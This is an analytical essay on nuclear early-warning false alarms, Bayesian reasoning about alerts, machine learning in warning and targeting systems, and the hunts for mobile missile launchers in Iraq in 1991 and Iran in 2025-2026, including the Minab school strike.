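On the night of 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's Oko satellites reported a missile launch in the United States and then several more. *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (Sweeney, 2022) gives the total as five. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the satellite command centre near Moscow, told his superiors that the alarm was false. He had been trained to expect hundreds of missiles, and no radar had confirmed the launches. The usual explanation is that the sensors registered sunlight reflected off high clouds as rocket exhaust.

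Petrov's judgement was correct, but whether it prevented a war is much less certain. The analyst Pavel Podvig, who runs the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, thinks it did not. In *Did Stanislav Petrov save the world in 1983?* (2022), he explains that at least three command centres stood between Petrov and the Soviet leadership, and that someone in them would have recognised the mistake. If nobody had, the leadership would at most have issued a preliminary command, readying the forces to retaliate. The forces would have fired only after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

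Vasily Lata, a retired lieutenant general, told a researcher from the Russian think tank PIR Center that the satellites were still on trial and that the system was not yet part of the procedure for ordering a launch. The think tank's article, *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), also points out that Petrov's story changed between interviews, for example on whether the soldiers watching the visual monitors had influenced the decision. Podvig sees no reason to doubt Petrov's account. The inconsistencies do not affect the main point that the computer classified the signal as an attack and the officer on duty disagreed. The satellites' designers had taken particular pride in leaving that assessment to computers.

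A CIA report published by the National Security Archive (2025), a research group in Washington, concluded, however, that the Soviet Union did have a doctrine of launch on warning and a strong bias towards striking first. The CIA drew on secret Warsaw Pact writings, whereas Podvig relies on Soviet command procedures and argues that geography left too little time to launch on warning even if the leadership had wanted to. Both could be partly right, since military writers can recommend what their own forces cannot yet do. Neither account suggests that an alarm from the satellites alone would have led to a launch.

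### What one alarm is worth

Bayes' rule can quantify Petrov's reasoning. Suppose a warning system gives one false alarm per 1,000 days and detects 99% of real attacks. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is 1 in 100,000, then 100,000 days will produce about 100 false alarms and one real attack, so an alarm has about a 1% chance of being real. If a crisis raises the chance of an attack that day to 1 in 100, an alarm from the same system has about a 91% chance of being real.

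| Chance of an attack that day | One false alarm per 1,000 days | One false alarm per 10,000 days | Two independent systems, each with one per 1,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 9% | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 99% | over 99.9% |

The last column counts only alarms that both systems give on the same day. On an ordinary day, adding a second system helps far more than making the first system ten times as reliable, provided the two do not make the same mistakes.

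Engineers can measure how often a system gives false alarms, but political leaders and their intelligence services have to judge the chance of an attack. A programme like RYaN could do harm by distorting that judgement, even if it plays no part in giving orders. If the true chance is 1 in 100,000 and bad intelligence convinces leaders that it is 1 in 100, they will treat an almost certainly false alarm as almost certainly real.

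The details of an alarm can lower the estimate again. Suppose a false alarm has a 50% chance of showing only a few missiles, and a real attack has a 1% chance of starting that way. Seeing only five missiles then divides the odds of a real attack by 50. In the crisis case, the probability falls from 91% to about 17%. Petrov had no such figures, but the small number of missiles was the best evidence that the alarm was false, and a system that reported only "attack" or "no attack" would not have shown it.

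### How close Able Archer came to war

Six weeks later, from 7 to 11 November, NATO headquarters held Able Archer 83, their yearly rehearsal for releasing nuclear weapons. The 1983 exercise had new message formats and a simulated rise through the alert levels, and some aircraft taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads. Some Soviet forces went on alert in response.

The advisory board concluded in 1990 that the United States might have put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". It found that Soviet helicopters had moved nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them, and that Warsaw Pact air forces had stopped all flights except intelligence missions from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. *Newly released documents shed light on 1983 nuclear war scare with Soviets* (Jones and Hoffman, 2021) reports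 from records released that year that fighter-bombers in East Germany were loaded with nuclear bombs and on 24-hour alert.

Miles argues that Soviet leaders never thought Able Archer was cover for an attack. The Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, had held an emergency meeting in September after Soviet forces shot down a South Korean airliner, but its first meeting after Able Archer dealt only with domestic business. East German officers knew the exercise's script in advance, and Soviet officers listened to NATO's nuclear communications and believed they would recognise a real order. Miles also dates the end of the alert to 9 November, just as the exercise began to practise the use of nuclear weapons, when a frightened government would have kept its forces ready. The new Pershing missiles were not yet in Germany, because the West German parliament had not approved them.

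Much of the story that the world came close to war comes from Gordievsky, who remembered a telegram to KGB posts about an American alert. Nobody has found the telegram in the archives, but the KGB's own archives remain largely closed. The former Soviet officials who deny that there was a scare also had reasons to play down any panic. The documents released in 2021 did not change Miles's mind, and a month after their release he published *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (2021).

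The evidence that Soviet leaders were about to strike first is weak, but there is much stronger evidence of an unusual alert in some air units. That alert could have been dangerous even if nobody in Moscow was afraid. Leonard Perroots, the American general in charge of air force intelligence in Europe, saw signs of it and advised against putting American forces on higher alert in response. The board called this decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed", because Perroots had no guidance on what the Soviet alert meant. In a 1989 reply to a memo from Perroots, two senior CIA officials accepted that another officer might have recommended an American alert, with serious risks of escalation. In 2025 the State Department removed the memo and the reply from its published history of the period, so researchers now depend on the National Security Archive's copies.

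### Russian and Chinese warning systems now

Russia's warning satellites are in poor condition, though outsiders cannot tell how poor. Russia had none for several years after 2015, when the last of the old ones failed. In December 2025 Podvig estimated in Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *The space segment of the Russian early-warning system* (2025) that perhaps only one of the new Tundra satellites still worked, because the others had stopped making their usual orbit corrections. Four days later, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Russian early-warning satellites may not be dead yet* (2026) partly retracted this estimate. Other observers had pointed out that four satellites began to drift west together in September 2025, which looked like a planned manoeuvre, and that they were still sending normal radio signals.

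If all four satellites work, they can probably watch every likely launch area continuously, according to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Early warning*, but reliable detection would probably require all ten planned satellites. Podvig had published no further update on the satellites by early December 2026.

Russia relies more on its early-warning radars than the United States does, and they too have had problems. Ukrainian drones attacked the Armavir site in southern Russia in May 2024 and appear to have damaged both of its radars. Podvig could not establish whether they had resumed operation (*Russian early-warning radar network in 2026*, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, 2026). About half of Russia's deployed strategic warheads (892 of 1,796, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) are on land-based missiles, which benefit most from a timely warning.

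China is moving towards launch on warning, which the Pentagon's 2025 report on the Chinese military calls "early warning counterstrike". California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China's Military* quotes the Pentagon's judgement that China probably made progress towards this capability in 2024 and will keep training for it until the end of the decade. The Heritage Foundation, drawing on the same report, says China probably launched two more warning satellites in 2024 and early 2025 and has probably loaded more than 100 silos with missiles suited to launch on warning.

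This would make China's silos harder to destroy before they fire. It would also expose China to the danger of false alarms, which it has largely avoided until now because a government that plans to wait out an attack before retaliating does not have to act on a warning. New systems are especially prone to false alarms because their operators have not yet learned what can trigger them, and Oko was about a year old when it reported the five missiles.

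### Gliders and intermediate-range missiles

A hypersonic weapon flies at more than five times the speed of sound. Long-range ballistic missiles have done this since the 1950s, and their warheads travel at more than 20 times the speed of sound. Hypersonic gliders are newer. A rocket lifts and releases the glider, as with an ordinary warhead, but it then glides through the upper atmosphere and can turn on the way. Russia has deployed one called Avangard on some of its intercontinental missiles, and Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Blog archive* lists an attempted test launch, probably of Avangard, in the second half of 2026.

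A glider does not arrive much sooner than a ballistic warhead fired over the same distance, because it follows a lower, shorter path but is slowed by friction with the air. However, the lower path means that radar near the target detects it much later. An intercontinental warhead climbs to over 1,000 kilometres, and the radar can see it about ten minutes before it lands. A glider at an altitude of 50 kilometres comes over the horizon only about 800 kilometres away and, at five kilometres per second, covers that distance in less than three minutes.

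Satellites still see the rocket that launches the glider, so a country with good satellites loses little of its first warning. It loses the radar confirmation, or gets it too late to use. Gliders are therefore a bigger problem for a country that depends mainly on radar, as Russia does. They also make it harder to work out the target, since a glider, unlike a ballistic warhead, could still turn towards a missile base, a capital or a neighbouring country. (Defending against gliders is a separate problem, which belongs with missile defence.)

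Intermediate-range missiles arrive sooner because they are launched closer to their targets. A 1987 treaty eliminated the Pershing II and banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, but it ended in 2019. Russia has since fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at Ukraine. United24 Media's *Russia's Use of Oreshnik Raises Questions Over Europe's Missile Detection Gaps* counts a strike in January 2026 as the missile's second known use. European countries have no working warning satellites of their own, so they depend on American ones for the earliest warning. France put two experimental satellites into orbit in 2009 but never followed them with an operational system.

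### When speed matters less

Less warning is dangerous mainly for a government that has to fire quickly or lose its weapons. If enough submarines and mobile launchers would survive, leaders can wait for the explosions and find out who attacked. According to Podvig, the Soviet Union planned to do this in 1983. The United States intended to deploy 108 Pershing IIs, far too few to destroy more than 1,000 Soviet silos. The missiles threatened command centres more, because a few warheads there might delay or prevent the order to retaliate.

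Slow weapons can also give leaders less warning than fast ones if they are detected later. The United States was sending cruise missiles to Europe along with the Pershing IIs. A cruise missile might take two hours or more to reach its target, but it flies close to the ground and, for most of the way, has no large rocket plume for a satellite to detect. If radar first detects it 50 kilometres from its target, the defender has about four minutes, which may be less time than a visible ballistic missile would leave.

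Faster communications and launch procedures can allow a government to wait longer before deciding whether to launch. If firing takes five minutes instead of ten, leaders can spend the extra five checking whether the alarm is real. They might also adapt to shorter warning times by abandoning launch on warning and hiding more of their weapons.

The opposite reaction is just as possible. In the report the National Security Archive published, the CIA judged that the Pershing II gave Soviet planners another reason to strike first if they thought NATO was about to use nuclear weapons. Shorter flight times are most dangerous when they threaten forces that cannot hide, or leaders who cannot pass on their authority to retaliate.

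### What machine learning can add to warning

Warning systems have to pick out a few missiles from a huge number of harmless signals. A Soviet official complained in 1985 that American computers had mistaken flocks of geese and forest fires for nuclear attacks. Fires, sunlight on clouds and gas flares occur every day, so engineers have plenty of examples for training a classifier to reject them. A program with fixed rules might check only whether a spot is bright enough, while a trained classifier can also use how the brightness changes, how the spot moves and where the sun is.

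Some of this work is under way. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that the American company Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024 to judge from an object's speed, shape and altitude whether it is a missile. Other programs could compare a new infrared signal with those of known missiles, or notice when a sensor's readings are typical of a fault. In September 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans to combine data from satellites, radars and other intelligence sources.

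This sensor fusion is particularly useful for gliders. Tracking programs for ballistic warheads can assume that gravity alone determines the path, so a few measurements are enough to predict the rest. With a glider, the program has to account for many possible turns and update their probabilities as new readings arrive. A machine learning model could learn from test flights and simulations which turns a glider can make and which it tends to make. It could also match a brief sighting by one satellite to a later one by another. But no program can determine where a glider will go before its controls have committed it to a direction.

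Fusion helps confirm an alarm only if the sensors provide independent evidence. Suppose a program detects a possible launch in the satellite data and lowers the threshold for radar detections in the same area. It will find faint missiles more often, but a radar "confirmation" will now partly reflect any error in the satellite data. Because the two systems are no longer independent, the 91% in the last column of the table above no longer applies. Operators would need to see what each sensor reported before the program combined the data.

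### Rare events, trust and deception

There are many recordings of missile launches, from tests, space flights and recent wars, but none of a large nuclear attack. Designers have to simulate one, so a trained program learns their assumptions about how an enemy would attack. Petrov's training also relied on such assumptions, which was a weakness because a real attack with a few missiles aimed at command centres might have looked very much like the false alarm.

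It is also hard to prove that a system's false alarms are rare enough. To be 95% confident that it gives fewer than one per 10,000 days, testers would need about 30,000 days, or 82 years, without a false alarm. They can save time by replaying old recordings through new software, but the recordings come from older sensors and may not include the unusual combination of sun, cloud and orbit that causes the next false alarm.

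A warning system that is nearly always right can also be hard to doubt. Shanahan, a retired American general who led the Pentagon's first centre for military AI, warns of automation bias in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025). This is the tendency to trust a machine too much, especially under time pressure and stress. If there were one false alarm every 10,000 days, most operators would never see one in their career, so they would have little practice in doubting the machine. Petrov found it easier to overrule the satellites because he knew they were new and imperfect.

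Shanahan is also concerned about AI outside the warning system. A language model that summarises intelligence could make an attack seem more likely than it is, and readers might not know that a model had written the summary. In terms of Bayes' rule, the error would raise the prior, which is the probability of an attack assumed before any sensor gives an alarm. An officer could then check the radar data perfectly and still reach the wrong conclusion.

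An enemy could also try to deceive the software by corrupting its training data, or by finding signals that it would misclassify but a person would not. An attacker would usually want to hide its missiles, since a false alarm could provoke retaliation. A third party that wanted two rivals to fight would try to cause a false alarm. Spoofing several kinds of sensor at once is hard, but breaking into the program that combines their readings might be easier, which is another reason to keep each sensor's separate readings.

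### Proposals for testing

Published accounts differ on how far AI has already entered nuclear warning. In September 2025, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, a policy proposal to the American government, states that early-warning sensors already use simpler forms of AI. The accounts probably differ partly because "AI" can mean anything from a program that filters radar signals to a language model that advises a general.

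The Federation's proposal asks the Pentagon and the agency that maintains American warheads to agree on a standard set of tests. Evaluators would test the software on data like those it would receive in use, have specialists attack it as an enemy might, and observe operators using it while tired, distracted or under pressure. The last test addresses automation bias. Evaluators could feed false alarms into a realistic exercise and compare how many the operators catch with and without the software's advice. If the software makes fewer mistakes than the old system but operators stop catching those that remain, the software and operators together may be no safer than before.

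The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, from September 2026, calls for every nuclear-armed state to hold regular, independent reviews of how its weapons could go off by accident, by mistake or without authority. Its author, Isabelle Williams, wants reviewers to drop the old assumption that a system can be fully tested before it enters service. Shanahan would add studies of ordinary military and intelligence software that feeds into nuclear decisions, and require officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning.

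Exercises can show how operators respond to a warning, and simulated attacks can find weaknesses in the software. Neither can establish how often the system will raise a false alarm in a real crisis, when both sides' forces are moving in ways that no peacetime recording contains. A government could allow for this uncertainty by requiring confirmation from a sensor that the software does not control, but if a submarine-launched missile were 12 minutes away, the government would have only about three minutes to get that confirmation.

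## Finding mobile launchers: Iraq in 1991 and Iran in 2025 and 2026

A government with mobile launchers can wait to see whether a warning of attack is real, provided the enemy cannot find the launchers. Nobody has ever hunted the launchers of a nuclear-armed state in wartime, so the best evidence comes from conventional wars. The search for Iraqi missiles in 1991 failed, but the campaigns against Iran in 2025 and 2026 were much more successful.

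### The Scud hunt

When an American-led coalition attacked Iraq in January 1991, Iraq began firing Soviet-designed Scud ballistic missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia. Many came from launchers mounted on lorries in the desert. Over the next six weeks, allied aircraft flew 2,493 sorties (flights by a single aircraft) against Scud targets, or about 58 a day, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Two*. British and American commandos also searched on the ground, and reportedly found nine launchers under one bridge on the road from Baghdad to Amman.

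Nobody has established how many mobile launchers the air raids destroyed. Aircrews reported hitting about 100, although the American commander, General Norman Schwarzkopf, had said that the allies had identified only 20. The US Air Force later commissioned the *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), directed by the political scientist Eliot Cohen. According to the US Department of Defense's *Scud Oxidizer Incidents*, the survey concluded that most of the 100, and possibly all, were decoys, other vehicles or objects that looked like Scuds to the aircraft's sensors. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Three* describes a dispute in 1992 over a claim that the raids had destroyed none. The claim came partly from William Ritter, a Marine reserve captain who had analysed Scuds at the American headquarters in Riyadh.

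The Iraqi crews hid under camouflage, often moved at night and drove off soon after firing. SOF News' *Desert Storm* adds that the launchers gave off no distinctive electronic signal and that elaborate decoys drew aircraft away. A pilot who saw the flash of a launch knew where the missile had come from, but still had to find the launcher in the dark before it left. The survey called the hunt "the most frustrating and least satisfactory aspect of the air campaign". *Square Peg in a Round Hole*, by the pseudonymous essayist secretaryrofdefenserock, describes a precedent from the Second World War. Allied bombers could not stop Germany's V-weapon attacks, which ended only when ground troops overran the launch sites.

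### What has improved since 1991

Roblin's *The Pentagon Learned the Hard Way That Scud Missile Hunting Wasn't Easy* lists better sensors, faster communications and drones among the main advances. Drones may matter most, because a large one can circle over the same district for a day, send live video to analysts on another continent and carry its own weapons. A fighter jet has to leave for fuel much sooner.

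Radar satellites cover the areas that drones cannot reach. A satellite sends out radio pulses and records the echoes. An antenna small enough to launch would produce a blurred picture, so a computer combines the echoes from a long stretch of the satellite's path, as if they came from one much larger antenna. Large metal vehicles usually show up as bright spots. A launcher 20 metres long and three metres wide covers about 60 pixels in an image with one-metre pixels, which is enough detail for a classifier to use. With ten-metre pixels, it covers less than one pixel. Most radar satellites can take either a detailed picture of a small area or a coarse picture of a large one. A moving vehicle appears smeared or in the wrong place, and the radio waves do not reach into tunnels or under bridges.

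Receivers on aircraft, ships and satellites pick up radio and radar signals, and comparing when a signal reaches several receivers can locate its source. Launcher crews can avoid being located this way by not transmitting. Data fusion combines data from different sensors, so that one sensor's detections can direct another. A signal might narrow the search to one valley, a satellite image might show a large vehicle there, and operators could send a drone to check whether it is a launcher.

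Classifiers speed up the step that used to take people longest, looking through the images. The best-known American program, Maven, began in 2017 as an attempt to sort drone footage with machine learning. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's figure fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. A Ukrainian drone developer told the paper that automatic targeting misses more than half of targets because they are camouflaged. The software has probably improved since 2024. These figures also leave out Maven's false-positive rate, which matters most in a search over a large area.

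### Ten million images

Suppose an attacker is searching 100,000 square kilometres, about the area of South Korea, for 100 launchers. The attacker divides the area into ten million images, each covering a square 100 metres on a side. If a classifier finds 90% of the launchers and wrongly flags one in every 10,000 of the other squares, analysts receive 90 correct detections and about 1,000 false positives, so only about 8% of the detections are launchers.

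The earlier example of 80 launchers among 100,000 vehicle-sized objects gave almost the same share, 7%, even though its false-positive rate was a hundred times as high. The better classifier gains little here because it has to examine a hundred times as many images.

| False-positive rate | False positives | Share of detections that are launchers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 47% |
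| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 90% |

An attacker can also improve the result by searching less ground. If intelligence shows that the launchers always stay close to certain roads, and the land along those roads makes up 5% of the area, the original classifier produces 50 false positives instead of 1,000, and 64% of the detections are real. Narrowing the search this way has the same effect as cutting the classifier's false positive rate to one-twentieth, but it fails if the enemy changes its habits.

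Repeated images are of limited help because a farm shed that resembles a launcher in one image will probably resemble one in the next. Comparing images taken at different times removes many of these errors by ruling out objects that have not moved. However, it does not rule out lorries mistaken for launchers, and it may rule out a real launcher that has sat under a net for a week.

Someone then has to check the detections. If 50 drones each took ten minutes per detection, checking 1,090 detections would take more than three and a half hours.

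### How a location ages

During those hours the launchers can drive away. At 40 kilometres an hour, a launcher can be up to 20 kilometres from its last known position after half an hour. A circle with that radius covers over 1,200 square kilometres, and doubling the delay quadruples the area. The last column below applies the same classifier, with one false positive per 10,000 squares, to the area the attacker would have to search again.

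| Time since the sighting | Greatest distance driven | Area of the circle | False positives inside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 3.3 km | 35 km² | 0.3 |
| 30 minutes | 20 km | 1,257 km² | 13 |
| 2 hours | 80 km | 20,106 km² | 201 |

Launchers need roads or firm ground, so the true area is smaller. The table still shows why a drone that stays overhead is so valuable, since it never has to start the search again. It also shows that having satellites pass over every five minutes instead of every 30, which takes roughly six times as many satellites, cuts the area to search by a factor of 36. If AI makes satellites much cheaper, as Pimpale expects, it could therefore help an attacker find launchers even if classifiers don't improve.

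### Israel's campaign in June 2025

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025 and fought for 12 days without losing a crewed aircraft. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Rising Lion's Air Offensive* reports that about 200 fighters dropped more than 330 weapons on over 100 targets on the first night. The first day's attacks killed the commander of Iran's missile forces and key subordinates, and damaged many air defences. Armed drones then flew constantly over key parts of Iran, where they found and struck numerous launchers, some shortly before they were due to fire.

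On 16 June the Israeli military said it had destroyed more than 120 launchers, a third of Iran's total, according to JNS, a news agency that covers Israel. Iran also had to pull missile forces out of the west of the country. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), citing the Israeli military, reported that they moved to central Iran and began launching from Isfahan. This put them further from Israel, so only their longer-range missiles could reach it.

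The missile researcher Fabian Hoffmann, quoted by the Ukrainian site Hvylya, calls this arguably the first air campaign to hit mobile launchers successfully on a large scale. He describes the results of the 1991 hunt, and of another in Iraq in 2003, as limited. The Israeli figures, like the aircrews' reports in 1991, come from a combatant, but videos of burning launchers and the fall in Iranian fire make a repeat of the 1991 failure unlikely. Surprise also helped. Ynet's *Game-changer partnership* says Iran's launch network in 2025 was not seriously prepared for a sudden attack.

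### The 2026 war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran together on 28 February 2026. The Irish Times' *The hunt for Iran's ballistic missile crews* (2026), a Financial Times article, describes the launcher crews' first days of the war. They waited in tunnels under tens of feet of rock, where they loaded the missile and entered its flight data, sometimes through a wire. They then had to come out through entrances that drones were watching. Israel and the United States appeared to be collapsing some entrances to force the crews to use others that were under observation.

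A trained crew at a prepared site could set up and fire in as little as ten minutes. At an unfamiliar roadside, levelling the vehicle and repeating the calculations could add another 30 minutes. After launch, satellites detected the missile's heat and passed the position to aircraft and drones. A crew that survived the search had to hide a vehicle up to 20 metres long and wait for a lorry to bring another missile. The lorry's journeys could give away the hiding place. Iran responded by scattering launchers among barns, thickets and bridges and training their crews to work without orders from superiors.

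Most of this success came from watching a few places closely. Operators watching a tunnel mouth with a drone do not need a classifier that can search ten million images, because they already know where the launcher will appear. A launch is even easier to detect, and satellites could already do it in 1991. In 2026, unlike in 1991, an armed aircraft was usually near enough to arrive before the launcher had gone far.

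The effect on Iran's rate of fire was immediate. The United States said that launches fell by almost 90% in four days. Iran fired as many as 165 ballistic missiles at the United Arab Emirates on the first day and seven on 5 March. Destroyed launchers explain part of this fall, but crews who expect to die when they leave their tunnels will also leave them less often. In a conventional war, keeping crews underground is nearly as useful to the attacker as destroying their launchers. It is far less useful in a disarming strike, because those crews can still fire nuclear missiles later.

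### Maven's part

By 2026 Maven had grown well beyond sorting drone footage. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describes how commanders could use it to list targets by type, rank them, choose a unit and a weapon for each, and get a new list after the strike, all within minutes. From late 2024 the system also included Anthropic's language model, Claude. The United States later barred Anthropic from military work because the company refused to be involved in autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and replaced it with OpenAI and others.

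The White House said that American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. These included over 2,000 command sites, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones. The figures show that software can help a staff process targets very quickly, but officials have not published how many launchers it found. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the American forces, also described speed, saying that AI tools helped to "sift through vast amounts of data in seconds". Judging by the public accounts, machine learning probably helped most with deciding where to send drones and which reports to read first, while control of the air made the attacks on launchers possible.

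### Destroyed, buried or blocked

Estimates of how many launchers Iran had left varied enormously, partly because they counted different things.

| Date in 2026 | Who made the estimate | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Israel | more than 300 destroyed | Israel's own claims |
| 9 March | Outside analysts | 100 to 200 left | A plausible range, with no reliable total |
| Early April | US intelligence | about half intact | May include launchers under rubble |
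| Early April | Israeli officials | about 25% operational | Leaves out launchers under rubble |
| Early May | US intelligence | about 70% still in the field | Mobile launchers across the country |

The March figures are from The Irish Times. Ynet's *US intelligence* reports both April estimates, which CNN obtained. The May estimate comes from classified assessments described in a New York Times article, which The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted as *U.S. intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities*.

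The two April estimates can both be right. Suppose Iran began with 400 launchers, and the attackers destroyed 200 and trapped another 100 behind collapsed tunnel entrances. An analyst who counts every undamaged launcher finds 200, or half the original launchers. One who counts only those that could fire that day finds 100, or 25%. The lower count is the better guide to what Iran could fire during the next few days, and the higher count to what it could fire after some weeks of digging.

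According to the American assessments, by May, after a ceasefire began on 8 April, Iran's digging had restored access to about 90% of its underground missile sites and to 30 of the 33 along the Strait of Hormuz. The United States had blocked many entrances instead of destroying what was inside because it had a limited number of bombs that could penetrate deep into rock, and commanders wanted to keep some for a possible war with China or North Korea. The attackers already knew where the tunnels were, and more accurate detection would not have removed the shortage of bombs.

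Reopened tunnels do not fully explain the rise to 70%. In the example, freeing every trapped launcher would bring the total back to 200, or 50%, not 280. The other 80 would have to come from repairs, new production or launchers that the attackers had wrongly counted as destroyed. The March figures support this. The figures of 300 destroyed and 100 to 200 left imply that Iran started with 400 to 500 launchers. A 30% loss would then be 120 to 150 launchers, at most half of what Israel had claimed in the first ten days alone. Some of Israel's 300 may have been damaged vehicles that Iran repaired, and some may have been decoys.

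The count from June 2025 raises a similar problem. If 120 launchers were a third of the total, Iran started with about 360. It lost at least 120, yet nine months later outside estimates implied that it had more than before the losses. Iran may have built replacements, but one of the totals could easily be wrong.

Estimates of Iran's remaining missiles also vary, and people sometimes confuse them with counts of launchers. In April Israeli ministers heard that Iran had 300 to 400 ballistic missiles left. The Jerusalem Post's *Only 21% of Iran's missile capacity left, Donald Trump says* reports the president's estimate in June. Fighting resumed in July, and by November American officials believed that Iran still had 1,500 to 2,500 missiles. Even the lower figure was more than half the estimated pre-war stock, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war,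 US intelligence says*. Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst of the Iranian military, told the Wall Street Journal that such estimates can be "extremely low confidence even with all the classified information".

An attacker considering a disarming strike would need a much better count than this. If the enemy had a third more launchers than the attacker knew about, destroying 95% of the known ones would still leave more than a quarter of the total.

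### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the 2026 war, two American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. A United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other published counts range from 156 to more than 170.

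The Associated Press established from satellite images and maps that the school had once been part of the neighbouring base of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's ideological army, before Iran fenced it off and converted it (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). American targeting records still listed it as a military site. In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and described it as "human error in wartime". *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, which the Oman Observer reprinted from the newspaper, adds that officers were supposed to check old records against recent images, and that Claude worked with Maven but did not directly create targets.

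Later reports described a larger role for AI. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes a July CNN report in which three sources said that the Pentagon's own software for developing targets had displayed warnings to verify the old intelligence, and that officials had ignored them for "expediency". In September Bloomberg, citing people involved in the Pentagon's inquiry, reported that Maven had included the wrongly labelled school among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. Some staff at the American headquarters trusted the recommendations too much. The software had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. The specialists who might have assessed the danger to civilians never looked at the site, an omission Bloomberg linked to staff cuts.

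These accounts are broadly compatible. The mistake began with an old record that nobody had corrected, not with a classifier that mislabelled a school as a base. Maven quickly passed that record on to people who had less time, and perhaps less inclination, to question it. Retired General David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. Bloomberg's account is consistent with this, since it describes Maven as informing a human decision. The Pentagon had not published its findings by then, so outsiders could not tell whether the staff would have caught the error without the software.

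The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, reports that the mission rejected the possibility that missiles aimed at the base had hit the school by accident. This finding is consistent with a bad record, because an accurate missile will hit whatever building is listed in the record.

If even 1% of the records behind 13,000 targets were out of date, 130 of the strikes would have hit something other than what the planners intended. The school was a fixed site, so officers could have spent another day checking it without losing much military advantage. A mobile launcher may escape during such a delay, which gives staff a reason to skip the check just when the evidence is freshest and least complete. In a nuclear strike, each such mistake would put a warhead on a place with no launcher.

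### Russia and China

The hunt in Iran depended on control of the air. Slow drones could circle over the tunnels because Iran's air defences had failed. Russia and China have far stronger defences, and American drones could not reach much of their territory even if it were undefended. An attacker would have to rely more on satellites and stealthy aircraft, and would usually lose sight of a launcher between observations.

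Russian and Chinese launchers also have more room to hide because their missiles fly farther. Iran's missiles could fly about 2,000 kilometres, so launchers aimed at Israel had to stay within that distance of it. An intercontinental missile can reach the United States from almost anywhere in Russia or China. If the 100 launchers in the search example could hide in a million square kilometres (about a tenth of China) instead of 100,000, the same classifier would produce about 10,000 false positives, and fewer than 1% of its detections would be real.

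Iran's crews also had to expose themselves repeatedly to keep firing. If each trip out of the tunnel carried a 20% chance of destruction, only about 11% of the launchers would survive ten trips (0.8¹⁰). Nuclear launchers already carry their missiles and have to fire only once, so at the same risk 80% would survive the one trip they need. Inflicting steady losses over five weeks can win a conventional campaign, but in a disarming strike the attacker would have to find nearly all the launchers before any fired, probably within minutes of the first explosion. Applied to China's 132 intercontinental launchers, even the Israeli estimate of early April, the more favourable to the attackers, would leave 33 able to fire.

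Mobile launchers are even harder to hit with weapons fired from far away. A drone overhead can hit a launcher within a minute or two of finding it. A missile from a submarine offshore takes 12 minutes to arrive. In that time a launcher moving at 40 kilometres an hour can travel eight kilometres, and an ordinary warhead cannot turn to follow it. A nuclear explosion can wreck an unprotected vehicle several kilometres from the aim point, so the attacker can miss by some distance and still destroy the launcher. But a missile from another continent takes half an hour, and the launcher could travel 20 kilometres in that time, which is too far for the explosion to reach.

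Tunnels could help either side. An attacker could trap the launchers by blocking the entrances, and a nuclear attacker might need to keep them trapped for only a few weeks to finish the war or destroy them. But it would have to know every entrance and close them all at nearly the same time, whereas the United States and Israel had weeks to close entrances in Iran. The defender can also use decoys, and it has years of peacetime to test which ones fool its own satellites. Classifiers might learn to distinguish decoys from real launchers by their lack of supply lorries and guards, but the defender could provide those too.

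The attacker's best chance is to strike while the launchers are still in their garrisons. Suppose there are 40 garrisons, each covering one square kilometre. Covering them all would take only 4,000 images of the kind in the search example, and the same classifier would produce a false positive in fewer than half of such searches. Machine learning could also help by quickly reporting when vehicles leave the gate and by tracking them while the area they could have reached is still small.

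Dispersing the launchers in a crisis removes most of this advantage. The defender could also keep some of them away from the garrisons at all times, as navies keep missile submarines at sea, but this would tire crews, wear down vehicles and increase the risk of accidents.

### North Korea

North Korea is closer to Iran's position than Russia or China is. It covers about 120,000 square kilometres, only slightly more than the area in the search example, and American and South Korean aircraft are based nearby. Its air defences are old. An attacker could plausibly keep drones over much of the country after the first days of a war, though the mountains would give launchers plenty of cover.

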